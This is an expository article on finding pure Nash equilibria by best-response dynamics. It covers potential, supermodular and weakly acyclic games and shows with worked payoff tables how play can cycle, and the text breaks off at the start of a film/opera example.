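# Best-response dynamics and tabu search for finding pure equilibria in finite games

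## Finite games, best responses and the search for a pure equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies, and each player's payoff depends on what all of them choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. An equilibrium is pure if each player settles on a single strategy, and some games have none of this kind. One way to look for a pure equilibrium is best-response dynamics, which starts from any combination of strategies and lets players switch, one at a time, to their best reply until nobody can gain by switching. This process may stop at an equilibrium or cycle forever. Tabu search, an optimisation technique, is meant to break such cycles by keeping a list of combinations or moves to which the search may not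 return for a while.

### Profiles, deviations and regret

A game in strategic form consists of n players and, for each player i, a finite set Sᵢ of strategies and a payoff function uᵢ. (Many papers write "action" for "strategy".) A profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) lists one strategy for every player, and uᵢ(s) is what player i receives when everyone plays their strategy in s. The symbol s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, so one can also write s as (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

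A unilateral deviation from s is a profile (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) in which exactly one player has changed strategy. The strategy tᵢ is a *better response* if it pays player i more than the current one does, that is, if uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(s). It is a *best response* if no strategy in Sᵢ pays player i more against s₋ᵢ. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player already plays a best response:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ in Sᵢ.

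Most profiles fail this test, some by a little and some by a lot. The usual measure of the failure is regret, which Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, define as the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

ε(s) = the maximum, over all players i and all strategies tᵢ in Sᵢ, of uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s).

Regret is never negative, because tᵢ may be the strategy player i is already playing. It is zero exactly at the pure equilibria. A profile with regret ε is an ε-equilibrium, which can be useful when the game has no exact pure equilibrium.

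In an example game with two players, one picks a row (T, M or B), the other picks a column (L, C or R), and each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

At (T,L) the row player gets 2 and cannot get more by switching rows. But the column player gets 1 and could get 2 by switching to C, so (T,L) is not an equilibrium. The other three cells in the upper left block fail in the same way: one player gets 2 and cannot gain by switching, while the other gets 1 and could get 2. In the four cells with payoffs 0, 0, either player could gain by switching alone. The only pure equilibrium is (B,R), where each player gets 3 and would get 0 by switching alone.

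The regret is 1 in the upper left block, 3 in the four cells with zero payoffs, and 0 at the equilibrium (B,R). The cells one move away from the equilibrium therefore have the highest regret in the game, so low regret is not a sign that an equilibrium is near.

### Letting the players move

The idea of players adjusting to each other in turn goes back to Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs who supply the same market, each choosing the most profitable output given the other's. If one of them strays from the equilibrium, he wrote, "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude" brings him back. The owners choose quantities on a continuous scale, so their steps can keep shrinking forever. In a finite game, the players either stop moving or return to a profile they have left.

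Best-response dynamics in a finite game starts from some strategy profile. At each step, one player switches to a best response to the others' current strategies. A player whose current strategy is already a best response keeps it, even if other strategies are equally good. Players don't look ahead and don't need to know each other's payoffs.

Best-response dynamics also need a rule for the order in which players move. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, compare two rules under which players move one at a time. Under the fixed rotation, which they call clockwork, players move in order from 1 to n and then start again. Under the random order, each step draws the next mover from all n players with equal probability, so the same player can be drawn twice in a row. Alternatively, all players can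 move at once, each best-responding to what the others played in the previous round.

The order of moves matters even in the small game above. Suppose play starts at (B,C). If the column player moves first, they switch to R and the search ends at the equilibrium (B,R). If the row player moves first, they switch to M, and no sequence of best responses leads from (M,C) to (B,R). If the first mover is chosen at random, the two outcomes are equally likely. If both players move at once, they land on (M,R), which neither could have reached from (B,C) by moving alone.

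Players who update simultaneously can keep jumping over pure equilibria. Two people who want to walk on the same side of a corridor but start on opposite sides will both switch, end up on opposite sides again, and switch back. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) explain in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that such a two-step loop implies two pure equilibria. If two players jump back and forth between (a,b) and (a′,b′), then a′ is a best response to b, and b is a best response to a′, so (a′,b) is a pure equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is (a,b′). Simultaneous play does have the advantage that the players don't have to agree on whose turn it is.

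Under all three rules, the search can stop once every player has had a turn without anyone changing strategy, because the current profile is then an equilibrium. This takes one round under simultaneous play and n consecutive turns under a fixed rotation. It can take longer with a random order.

### The best-response graph

One can put all possible moves into a single picture. Draw a node for every profile, and draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever the two differ in one player's strategy only, that player's strategy in s′ is a best response, and the move strictly raises that player's payoff. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, use this definition. For the 3-by-3 game the arrows are these:

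| Profile | Regret | Row player's arrow | Column player's arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (T,L) | 1 | none | to (T,C) |
| (T,C) | 1 | to (M,C) | none |
| (M,C) | 1 | none | to (M,L) |
| (M,L) | 1 | to (T,L) | none |
| (T,R) | 3 | to (B,R) | to (T,C) |
| (M,R) | 3 | to (B,R) | to (M,L) |
| (B,L) | 3 | to (T,L) | to (B,R) |
| (B,C) | 3 | to (M,C) | to (B,R) |
| (B,R) | 0 | none | none |

The pure equilibria are exactly the nodes without outgoing arrows, because an arrow leaves a node s if and only if some player can gain at s by switching to a best response. When players move one at a time, play follows the arrows, and the order of play decides which arrow is taken where there are several. Simultaneous play is not a walk on this graph, because several players can change strategies in one step.

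A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that the walk can move around in but cannot leave. Every finite game has at least one, since a walk on finitely many profiles cannot keep reaching new ones forever. In the 3-by-3 game, one sink equilibrium is the single profile (B,R) and the other is the four profiles of the upper left block.

Drawing an arrow for every better response, not only the best ones, gives a larger graph on the same nodes. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) argue that this larger graph is the better model of a game, and they list its other names, including response graph, state graph and better-response graph. In the 3-by-3 game it has sixteen arrows, while the best-response graph has twelve. One of the four extra arrows goes from (T,R) to (T,L), which raises the column player's payoff from 0 to 1, although C would give 2. In games without ties, the two graphs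 have the same pure equilibria. Their sink equilibria with more than one profile can differ, and the best-response graph may have some that the larger graph lacks.

For two-player games, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, use a simpler graph whose nodes are strategies instead of profiles, with an arrow from each strategy to the opponent's best response to it. The 3-by-3 game then has six nodes and six arrows: T→C, C→M, M→L, L→T, B→R and R→B. A pure equilibrium is a pair of strategies that point at each other, here B and R. A loop of length two is therefore an equilibrium in this graph, whereas a loop in the graph of profiles can keep the players from reaching one. If there are no ties, exactly one arrow leaves each strategy, so two different loops can never share a node. Players who strictly alternate follow the arrows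 and stay in any loop they reach.

### What a search saves

A game with nine cells can be searched without any dynamics, but the number of profiles grows quickly with the size of the game. If n players have m strategies each, there are mⁿ profiles. Confirming that a given profile is an equilibrium takes far fewer evaluations. If each evaluation yields all players' payoffs at one profile, it takes n(m − 1) + 1, one for the profile itself and m − 1 for each player's alternatives.

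| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Evaluations to confirm one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 46 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 91 |

A single improving deviation rules a profile out, so rejecting a profile often takes even less computation than confirming an equilibrium. But proving that a game has no pure equilibrium requires evaluating every profile if nothing is known about the payoffs in advance, because any unevaluated profile might give all players payoffs so high that none would deviate.

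Search is not worthwhile if the whole table is already in a computer's memory, because one pass is enough to find every pure equilibrium. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, the pass marks the cell with that player's highest payoff. A cell marked for every player is a pure equilibrium. In the 3-by-3 game the row player's marks fall on (T,L), (M,C) and (B,R), the column player's on (T,C), (M,L) and (B,R), and only (B,R) has both. The work grows in proportion to the size of the table, so it takes about as long as reading the table in. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, call the computation "trivially feasible in polynomial time" for this reason. QuantEcon's *pure_nash*, a module in a Python library for economists, lists all the pure equilibria of a stored game by brute force. It finds one for the prisoner's dilemma and none for matching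 pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

Local search also helps in two other situations. In one, the payoff table does not exist yet and each cell takes a long time to fill. Jordan and colleagues consider games of this kind, where a simulator produces the payoffs of a profile. If one run takes a minute, computing the whole table for five players with ten strategies each takes 69 days, while confirming that one profile is an equilibrium takes 46 minutes. Some earlier methods for choosing what to simulate needed at least a few samples of every profile, but a search that moves from profile to profile can skip most of them. Jordan and colleagues use the term revealed-payoff model for the setting in which each query returns the exact payoffs of one profile, and they distinguish it from the noisy case, in which a query returns only a random sample.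 *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) also studies how to find an equilibrium from "some but not all of the game's payoffs", and measures algorithms by the number of queries they make.

The same count applies to best-response dynamics. Finding one player's best response takes up to m − 1 new evaluations, one for each of that player's alternatives against the others' current strategies. A full round in which nobody moves takes up to n(m − 1), and these are exactly the evaluations needed to confirm an equilibrium. Best-response dynamics therefore needs no separate equilibrium check, but it must complete a full round without a move before it can stop.

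In the other situation, the payoffs are quick to compute but the table is too large to write out. Gottlob and colleagues give the example of five friends who each choose between a film and an opera, and who each care only about what one or two of the others do. The full table has 32 profiles with five payoffs each, or 160 numbers. Separate tables for each person, covering only that person and the friends who matter to them, need just 28 numbers in total. With thirty people who each care about three others, the small tables hold 480 numbers, while the full table has more than a billion cells.

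In congestion games, players choose among shared facilities, and the payoff from a facility depends on how many others use it. These games, too, can be described with far fewer numbers than their payoff tables contain. Jordan and colleagues used a version with four players and four facilities. Any subset of the facilities is a strategy, so each player has sixteen strategies and the game has 65,536 profiles. Sixteen numbers describe the game completely by giving the payoff from each facility when zero, one, two or three other players use it. A player can find a best response by adding up the relevant numbers for each of the sixteen subsets and choosing the subset with the largest sum, without writing out the payoff table.

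## Proofs of convergence: games in which improvement must end

In the 3-by-3 game above, play that enters the upper left block never leaves it. In a congestion game, improving play always stops, whatever the starting profile and order of moves, because one can assign each profile a number that rises with every improving move. Other games lack such a number, and in some of them best-response play is sure to stop only from certain starting profiles or under certain orders of play.

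### Potential functions

An improvement path is a sequence of strategy profiles in which one player switches to a better response at each step. A path of payoff-raising best responses is a special case, so if every improvement path ends, best-response dynamics end too.

A function P on the profiles of a game is a potential function if it rises whenever any player makes an improving unilateral deviation. P rises at every step of an improvement path, so the path can never return to a profile it has left. Since a finite game has finitely many profiles, the path must end, and it can end only at a profile where no player has a better response, which is a pure equilibrium. Yildiz (2024) notes in *Potential Games* that the number of profiles bounds the length of the path, though that can still be a very large number of steps. The existence of an equilibrium also follows without considering paths,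 since no player can gain by leaving a profile where P is highest.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named this class of games in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. They say that a game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path ends. Milchtaich (2026) proves in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* that a game has this property exactly when it has a potential. To construct the potential when no improvement path returns to a profile, let P(s) be minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts at s. An improving move from s to t can be put in front of any improvement path from t, so the longest path from t is shorter than the longest path from s, and P rises. The same construction works for best-response moves alone.

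Monderer and Shapley distinguish potentials by how closely they follow the payoffs. An exact potential changes by the same amount as the mover's payoff:

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s) = P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(s) for every player i, profile s and strategy tᵢ.

An ordinal potential only has to agree in sign, so that P rises exactly when the mover gains. This game has an ordinal potential but no exact one:

| | L | R |
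| --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

An exact potential would have to rise by the same amount along both paths from (T,L) to (B,R). If the row player moves first, each player gains 1 by moving, so the potential would have to rise by 2. If the column player moves first, the column player gains 1 and the row player then gains 2, so it would have to rise by 3. The game therefore has no exact potential, but the number of players who have left their first strategy is an ordinal potential.

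Ties make a further difference. In the next game, play can go from (T,L) to (B,L), then (B,R), then (T,R), where it stops.

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along this path form a potential function, but the game has no ordinal potential. The column player is indifferent between (T,L) and (T,R), so an ordinal potential would need the same value at both, yet it would also have to rise three times between them. A game without ties has an ordinal potential exactly when its graph of better responses has no cycle, a test that Biggar and Shames use throughout.

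### Rosenthal's potential for congestion games

The best-known potential is older than the name. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, introduced the congestion games mentioned above, in which players share facilities, or resources, such as roads. Each user of resource r pays dᵣ(k) when k players use it, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources chosen. Write kᵣ for the number of users of r in profile s, and let

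Φ(s) = the sum, over all resources r, of dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(kᵣ).

When one player switches strategy, a resource in both the old and the new strategy keeps the same number of users, so its cost and its terms in Φ stay the same. A resource that the player leaves goes from k users to k − 1, and Φ loses the term d(k), which was the player's cost for using it. A resource that the player joins goes from k users to k + 1, and Φ gains the term d(k + 1), which is the player's cost for using it. Φ therefore changes by exactly the change in the player's total cost. Players want low costs, so −Φ is an exact potential.

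In one example, three players each choose between two links. With k users, link A delays each user by k, and link B delays each user by 2k. All three players start on B.

| Profile | Delay on A | Delay on B | Φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| three on B | – | 6 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |
| one on A, two on B | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| two on A, one on B | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| three on A | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

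The first player to move cuts their delay from 6 to 1, and Φ falls by 5. The second cuts theirs from 4 to 2, and Φ falls by 2. Play then stops, because the player left on B would raise their delay from 2 to 3 by switching, and either player on A would raise theirs from 2 to 4.

Φ differs from the players' total delay. The first move lowers the total from 18 to 9, partly because the two players who stay on B save 2 each. The mover ignores that saving, and the change in Φ excludes it. The derivation does not require delays to grow with use, so it also covers resources whose delays fall as more players share them. Monderer and Shapley proved a converse, that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game.

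The derivation does require that congestion on a resource affect all its users equally. If the same traffic affects two drivers differently, there is no common sum d(1) + … + d(k) to track. Milchtaich showed in 1996 that the finite improvement property can then fail. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) examines his example, which has two players with three strategies each. Better responses can cycle through six profiles, but best responses always stop.

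### Supermodular games: moving in one direction

In a supermodular game, each player's strategies are ordered from low to high, and a player's higher strategies become more attractive when the others choose higher ones. Formally, if tᵢ is higher than sᵢ, the gain from switching from sᵢ to tᵢ, uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), never shrinks when other players switch to higher strategies. Bank runs are a standard example, since withdrawing makes more sense the more other depositors withdraw.

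Best responses therefore move up with the others' strategies. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) explains that if a player has several best responses, both the lowest and the highest move up. Suppose everyone starts at their lowest strategy and each mover takes their lowest best response. The first mover can only go up. That makes higher strategies more attractive to everyone else, so nobody who moved up earlier wants to come back down, and every later move is also upward. With n players and m strategies each, there can be at most n(m − 1) moves. For ten players with ten strategies each, that is at most 90 moves in a game with ten billion profiles.

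The process ends at the lowest equilibrium because play stays at or below every equilibrium e. It starts at or below e, and when a player's opponents are all at or below e, the player's lowest best response is at or below their own strategy in e. Starting at the top and taking highest best responses gives the highest equilibrium by the same argument. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (2015) calls this procedure the Robinson–Topkis algorithm.

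When play starts in the middle of the strategy order, some players may want to move up while others want to move down. With two players and unique best responses, best-response play still has to stop. If player 1's second choice is at least as high as the first, player 2's next reply is at least as high as the one before, so player 1's third choice is at least as high as the second, and so on. If player 1's second choice is lower, the choices move down in the same way. Better-response play lacks this guarantee. Biggar and Shames reproduce a 4-by-5 game by Ulrich Berger, with a slightly weaker form of supermodularity, in which better-response play can cycle.

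Three players are enough for best responses to cycle. Put players 1, 2 and 3 in a circle, and let each choose Low or High. Player 2 earns 1 for matching player 1 and 0 otherwise; player 3 does the same with player 2, and player 1 with player 3. The game is supermodular, and its only equilibria are LLL and HHH. Yet best responses can go round the other six profiles forever:

HLL → HHL → LHL → LHH → LLH → HLH → HLL.

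The movers are players 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3.

In a supermodular game, some sequence of best responses leads from any starting profile to an equilibrium. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) shows this for games with two strategies per player and unique best responses. First, only players who want to switch to the low strategy move, until none is left. Then only players who want to switch to the high strategy move. After the first phase, every player on the high strategy wants to stay there, and each upward move strengthens that preference. The second phase therefore ends at an equilibrium, after at most 2n moves in total.

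Going down and then up leads to the lowest equilibrium that best responses can reach from the given start, and going up and then down leads to the highest. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) already describes these two extremes. Neary adds that the range between them can only narrow as players move, in any order or all at once, even if play cycles.

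In Neary's example, six people in a network each prefer option b if more than 60% of their neighbours choose it. The game has four equilibria. If persons 2, 4, 5 and 6 start on b, best responses can reach three of them, including everyone on a and everyone on b. If person 1 moves first, only the equilibrium with everyone on b remains possible, whereas if person 6 moves first, only the other two do.

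### Weakly acyclic games: a cycle with a way out

The three copying players can cycle forever or reach an equilibrium, depending on who moves. At each of the six profiles on the cycle, two players want to move. One player's move continues the cycle, and the other's leads to the equilibrium LLL or HHH. Games like this are weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile, some path of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium.

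H. Peyton Young introduced the idea in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). His definition also allowed moves between equally good best responses, as Milchtaich points out, while Apt and Simon require only a path of better responses. Here the term means a path of best responses that each raise the mover's payoff, unless better responses are mentioned.

A random order of play eventually leaves the cycle. If the next copying player is drawn at random, three outcomes are equally likely: the move leads to an equilibrium, the move continues the cycle, or the player is already satisfied. The chance of still being on the cycle after t draws is therefore (2/3)ᵗ, or about 3 in 10,000 after twenty draws.

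The general proof works the same way. In a finite weakly acyclic game, there is a number L such that play can reach an equilibrium from any profile in at most L best responses. Random draws follow such a path with probability at least some p > 0, so a block of L draws fails to reach an equilibrium with probability at most 1 − p. The chance that k blocks in a row all fail is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. If the game is not weakly acyclic, some starting profile has no best-response path to an equilibrium, so random play from there never reaches one. *On terminating improvement in two-player games* (2014) states that a finite game is weakly acyclic if and only if random play reaches an equilibrium with probability one. This assumes that a mover with several best responses also picks among them at random. The proof gives little information about the waiting time, since p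 can be tiny.

When players move in a fixed rotation, convergence can depend on the order. If the copying players move in the order 1, 2, 3, then player 1 copies player 3, player 2 copies player 1, and all three match after one round. In the order 3, 2, 1, play that starts at HLL cycles forever. Simultaneous play can also cycle, because the three players keep passing their strategies round the circle. Randomness can prevent this too. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2004 result of Young's that best-response dynamics with inertia, in which players sometimes randomly keep their current strategies, reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game.

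In a two-player game without ties, changing the order of play cannot help best-response dynamics escape a cycle. Once one player has moved to a best response, only the other can want to move, and that player has only one best response, so the rest of the path is forced. A path that enters a cycle never leaves it, and the game is therefore weakly acyclic only if it has no best-response cycle.

Milchtaich defines a weak potential as a function of the strategy profile that at least one best response raises at every profile that is not an equilibrium, although other best responses may lower it. Milchtaich shows that a game has a weak potential exactly when it is weakly acyclic. In such a game, one weak potential is P(s), defined as minus the number of best responses on the shortest best-response path from s to an equilibrium.

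Nikolai Kukushkin proved in 2002 that every finite game with perfect information, in which players move in sequence and see everything that has happened, has a weak potential. Improvements can still cycle in these games, because a strategy is a plan for every position, including positions that play never reaches. A player who improves their strategy can also change the plan at unreached positions without affecting their own payoff, and that change may later give the opponent a reason to move there. Milchtaich proves that the cycles disappear if players leave out such unnecessary changes.

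### Games whose subgames have one equilibrium

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives a way to show that a game is weakly acyclic without tracing its paths. The condition concerns subgames, the games that remain after deleting some of the players' strategies. If every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic, even when players move only by best responses.

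The proof is by induction on the size of the game. Suppose the theorem holds for all smaller games, but best responses from some profile s never reach the game's only equilibrium e. We then collect all strategies that appear in profiles reachable from s.

- If the collection contains all of e, then at some reachable profile a player j is already playing their part of it. Hold j there. In the smaller game that remains, e is the only equilibrium, so best responses by the other players lead to it.
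- If part of e is missing, the collected strategies form a smaller game with an equilibrium e′ of its own, and best responses lead there from s. But e′ is not an equilibrium of the full game, so some player has a best response that leaves it. That best response is reachable from s, so it was in the collection all along, and e′ was no equilibrium of the smaller game either.

Both cases end in a contradiction.

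Extra equilibria in the subgames can make escape impossible. Satoru Takahashi and Tetsuo Yamamori showed that in two-player games, having at least one equilibrium in every subgame still guarantees an escape. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that the same condition is enough in three-player games without ties if one player has two strategies and another has two or three. It is not enough in some 3×3×3 and 2×4×4 games. With four or more players, it can fail even when everyone has only two strategies.

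The motivating example comes from internet routing. Three routers each choose where to send traffic for a common destination, and each would rather go through one particular neighbour than directly, provided that neighbour's own route suits it. The only equilibrium has all three sending traffic directly. A temporary link failure can start a six-step cycle of best responses, which repeats forever if the routers keep updating in the order 2, 1, 3. With random activation, the network settles with probability one.

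The condition is hard to check from a payoff table alone, because a game with five players and ten strategies each has about 10¹⁵ subgames but only 100,000 strategy profiles. It is mainly useful when the structure of a problem guarantees unique equilibria, as in the routing example.

### Choosing who moves

Apt and Simon focus on the order of play. They define a scheduler as a rule that picks the next mover among the players who are not playing a best response, and they classify games by how much information this rule needs for every path to end.

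The simplest schedulers are priority lists, where the first dissatisfied player on a fixed list moves. Others choose based on the whole set of dissatisfied players, the current profile, or the entire history. Using the history never helps more than using the current profile. But a rule based on profiles may need an entry for each of mⁿ profiles, while a priority list has only n entries.

The three copying players always stop if a priority list decides who moves, but they may not stop if they move in rotation. They could keep cycling only if the list put player 2 before player 1, player 1 before player 3, and player 3 before player 2, which is impossible. Apt and Simon prove a similar result for any number of players in a circle who can also opt out for a payoff of 0.

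They also consider games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never a best response. In these games, the dynamics converge if the next player to move is always the one who has gone longest without playing a best response. Each player then soon drops any strategy due for deletion and never plays it again. One such game is the beauty contest, in which players name numbers from 1 to 100 and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize.

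No scheduler can guarantee convergence in some weakly acyclic games. In a 2-by-3 example by Apt and Simon, only one player can improve by moving at each profile of a cycle, and escaping the cycle depends on which of two equally good best responses the moving player picks. Apt and Simon identify nine classes of weakly acyclic games, which reduce to five for two-player games.

### How the classes fit together

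Two more games, which follow examples by Apt and Simon but have different payoffs, are useful for comparing the classes. In the first one, better responses can cycle but best responses cannot:

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Better responses can cycle from (T,L) to (T,C), (B,C), (B,L) and back to (T,L). But the column player's best response to T is R, and (T,R) is an equilibrium.

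In the second game, better responses can escape a cycle that traps best responses:

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Best responses cycle through (T,L), (M,L), (M,C) and (T,C). At (T,C) the column player could also improve by choosing R, which would lead to the equilibrium (B,R), but L gives a higher payoff.

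Each class in the table below contains the one above it.

| Class | A game in it that the class above lacks |
| --- | --- |
| exact potential | – |
| ordinal potential | the 2-by-2 game whose two routes add up to 2 and 3 |
| potential function (better responses always stop) | the 2-by-2 game with a tie |
| best responses always stop | the 2-by-3 game |
| weakly acyclic by best responses | the three copying players |
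| weakly acyclic by better responses | the second game, with three rows |

Biggar and Shames state the last inclusion in reverse, but their example, which better responses can escape but best responses cannot, supports the order given here.

Supermodular games with unique best responses are weakly acyclic, but a supermodular game need not have a potential, as the game of the copying players shows. The game with three players on two links has an exact potential but is not supermodular, however the links are ordered for each player. Two links have only two orders, so two of the three players must share one, and each of those two finds a link less attractive when the other uses it.

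The 3-by-3 game in the previous section has a pure equilibrium but belongs to none of these classes. Play cannot leave its upper left block, even if players may choose any better response instead of only a best response.

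## Counterexamples: how best responses cycle

In a finite game, best-response play that never stops keeps returning to earlier strategy profiles. This can happen because the game has no pure equilibrium, because play cannot reach one from its starting profile, because the order of moves keeps selecting players whose best responses do not lead to one, or because all the players move at once.

### No equilibrium to find

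In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, exactly one player is losing at each profile, and that player would win by turning their coin over. Starting from (Heads, Heads), the column player moves first, the players then alternate, and play returns to (Heads, Heads) after four moves. The order of play doesn't matter because only one player can gain by moving at each profile. For the same reason, simultaneous best responses cycle through the same four profiles.

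A circle of three players can fail in the same way. Let each choose Low or High, and let each want to differ from the player before them in the circle (player 1 from player 3). Three players in a circle cannot alternate between two strategies, so somebody always matches the player before them and wants to switch. Unless all three agree, exactly one player does, and their move passes the problem on to the next:

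LLH → LHH → LHL → HHL → HLL → HLH → LLH.

From LLL or HHH, any move leads into this loop. James Jordan introduced the game in 1993, and Biggar and Shames note that some authors call it Mismatching Pennies.

### An equilibrium out of reach

The 3-by-3 game of the earlier sections does have a pure equilibrium, (B,R), where each player gets 3. It also has the loop (T,L) → (T,C) → (M,C) → (M,L) → (T,L). Here is where one-at-a-time play ends up from each of the nine profiles:

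| Start | Row player moves first | Column player moves first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (B,R) | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| (T,R), (M,R) | equilibrium | loop |
| (B,L), (B,C) | loop | equilibrium |
| (T,L), (T,C), (M,C), (M,L) | loop | loop |

The first mover's starting strategy doesn't matter, because they replace it immediately. If the row player goes first, only the starting column matters. R leads to the equilibrium, while L and C lead to the loop. Whichever player goes first, three of the nine starts reach the equilibrium. Choosing the first mover by coin toss does no better on average.

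Neither best responses nor better responses lead out of the loop, because a player who unilaterally leaves the upper left block gets 0. Both players would gain by moving to (B,R) together, but no single deviation takes them there.

Every best-response loop in a two-player game without ties is a trap of this kind, as the previous section showed. Each strategy in the graph that Karelas and colleagues use therefore leads to exactly one loop or equilibrium. T, M, L and C lead to the loop, and B and R lead to the equilibrium.

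Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" Is Better Than "Best"*, show that when two players have K strategies each, best-response play makes at most 2K − 2 moves before it either stops or enters a loop by returning to a row or column it has already visited. They also prove that in large two-player games with random payoffs, best-response play almost always ends in a loop.

### A loop that the right mover can leave

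In Rosenthal's congestion games, all players using a resource get the same payoff from it, and every sequence of improving moves ends. Milchtaich's *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (1996) studies games in which players can get different payoffs from the same resource, even with the same number of users. Each player picks one resource, and their payoff never rises when more players use it.

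His example of a best-response cycle has three players and three resources. Each player has a favourite and a second choice, and finds the remaining resource far worse.

| Player | Favourite | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | resource 3 | resource 2 |
| 2 | resource 1 | resource 3 |
| 3 | resource 2 | resource 1 |

In round numbers that keep Milchtaich's ordering, the favourite is worth 6 to a player who has it alone and 0 if shared. The second choice is worth 4 alone and 1 if shared. Best responses can then go round six profiles, but at each of them a second player also wants to move, and that player's move ends the search:

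| Resources of players 1, 2, 3 | Move that continues the loop | Move that ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 1 | player 1 to 3 | player 2 to 3, reaching 2, 3, 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | player 2 to 3 | player 3 to 2, reaching 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | player 3 to 2 | player 1 to 2, reaching 2, 3, 1 |
| 3, 3, 2 | player 1 to 2 | player 2 to 1, reaching 3, 1, 2 |
| 2, 3, 2 | player 2 to 1 | player 3 to 1, reaching 2, 3, 1 |
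| 2, 1, 2 | player 3 to 1 | player 1 to 3, reaching 3, 1, 2 |

The players move around the loop in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, so that fixed rotation can run forever. In the rotation 3, 2, 1, play that starts anywhere on the loop reaches an equilibrium within two turns. This is because the game has the same structure as the game of the three copying players. Player 1 wants their favourite exactly when player 2 has theirs, player 2 copies player 3 in the same way, and player 3 copies player 1.

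A cycle needs at least three players, because with two players best responses always stop. A player's move can hurt the other only by putting both on the same resource. The other player then leaves for their best alternative, which makes the first player's resource less crowded and some other one more crowded, so neither wants to move again. With only two resources, even better responses always stop, for any number of players. One of Milchtaich's motivating cases had two resources. Six sticklebacks, fed from both ends of a tank, split up in proportion to the food at each end.

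Every game of this type has a pure equilibrium, which Milchtaich proves by letting the players join one at a time. Suppose the players already present are in equilibrium and a newcomer takes their best resource, which now has one extra user. If one of its users wants to leave as a result, they move to their own best resource, which then has the extra user instead, and so on. A player who has moved chose their resource when it was at its most crowded and every other resource was at its least crowded, so they don't want to move again before the next player joins. Each newcomer therefore sets off at most one move per player, and all n players are in equilibrium after at most n(n + 1)/2 moves.

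Milchtaich extends the argument to games where all players are present from the start. From any profile, some path of best responses reaches an equilibrium in at most r·n(n + 1)/2 moves, where n is the number of players and r is the number of resources. For ten players and ten resources, the bound is 550 moves in a game with ten billion profiles.

The proof requires all players to add equally to the crowd. Milchtaich also gives a game with no pure equilibrium, in which three players count as 1, 2 and 3 users. Each player effectively chooses between two resources, and their best response is always the opposite of what the player before them does, as in Jordan's circle.

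### Moving at the same time

Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other an opera.

| | Film | Opera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Film** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Opera** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

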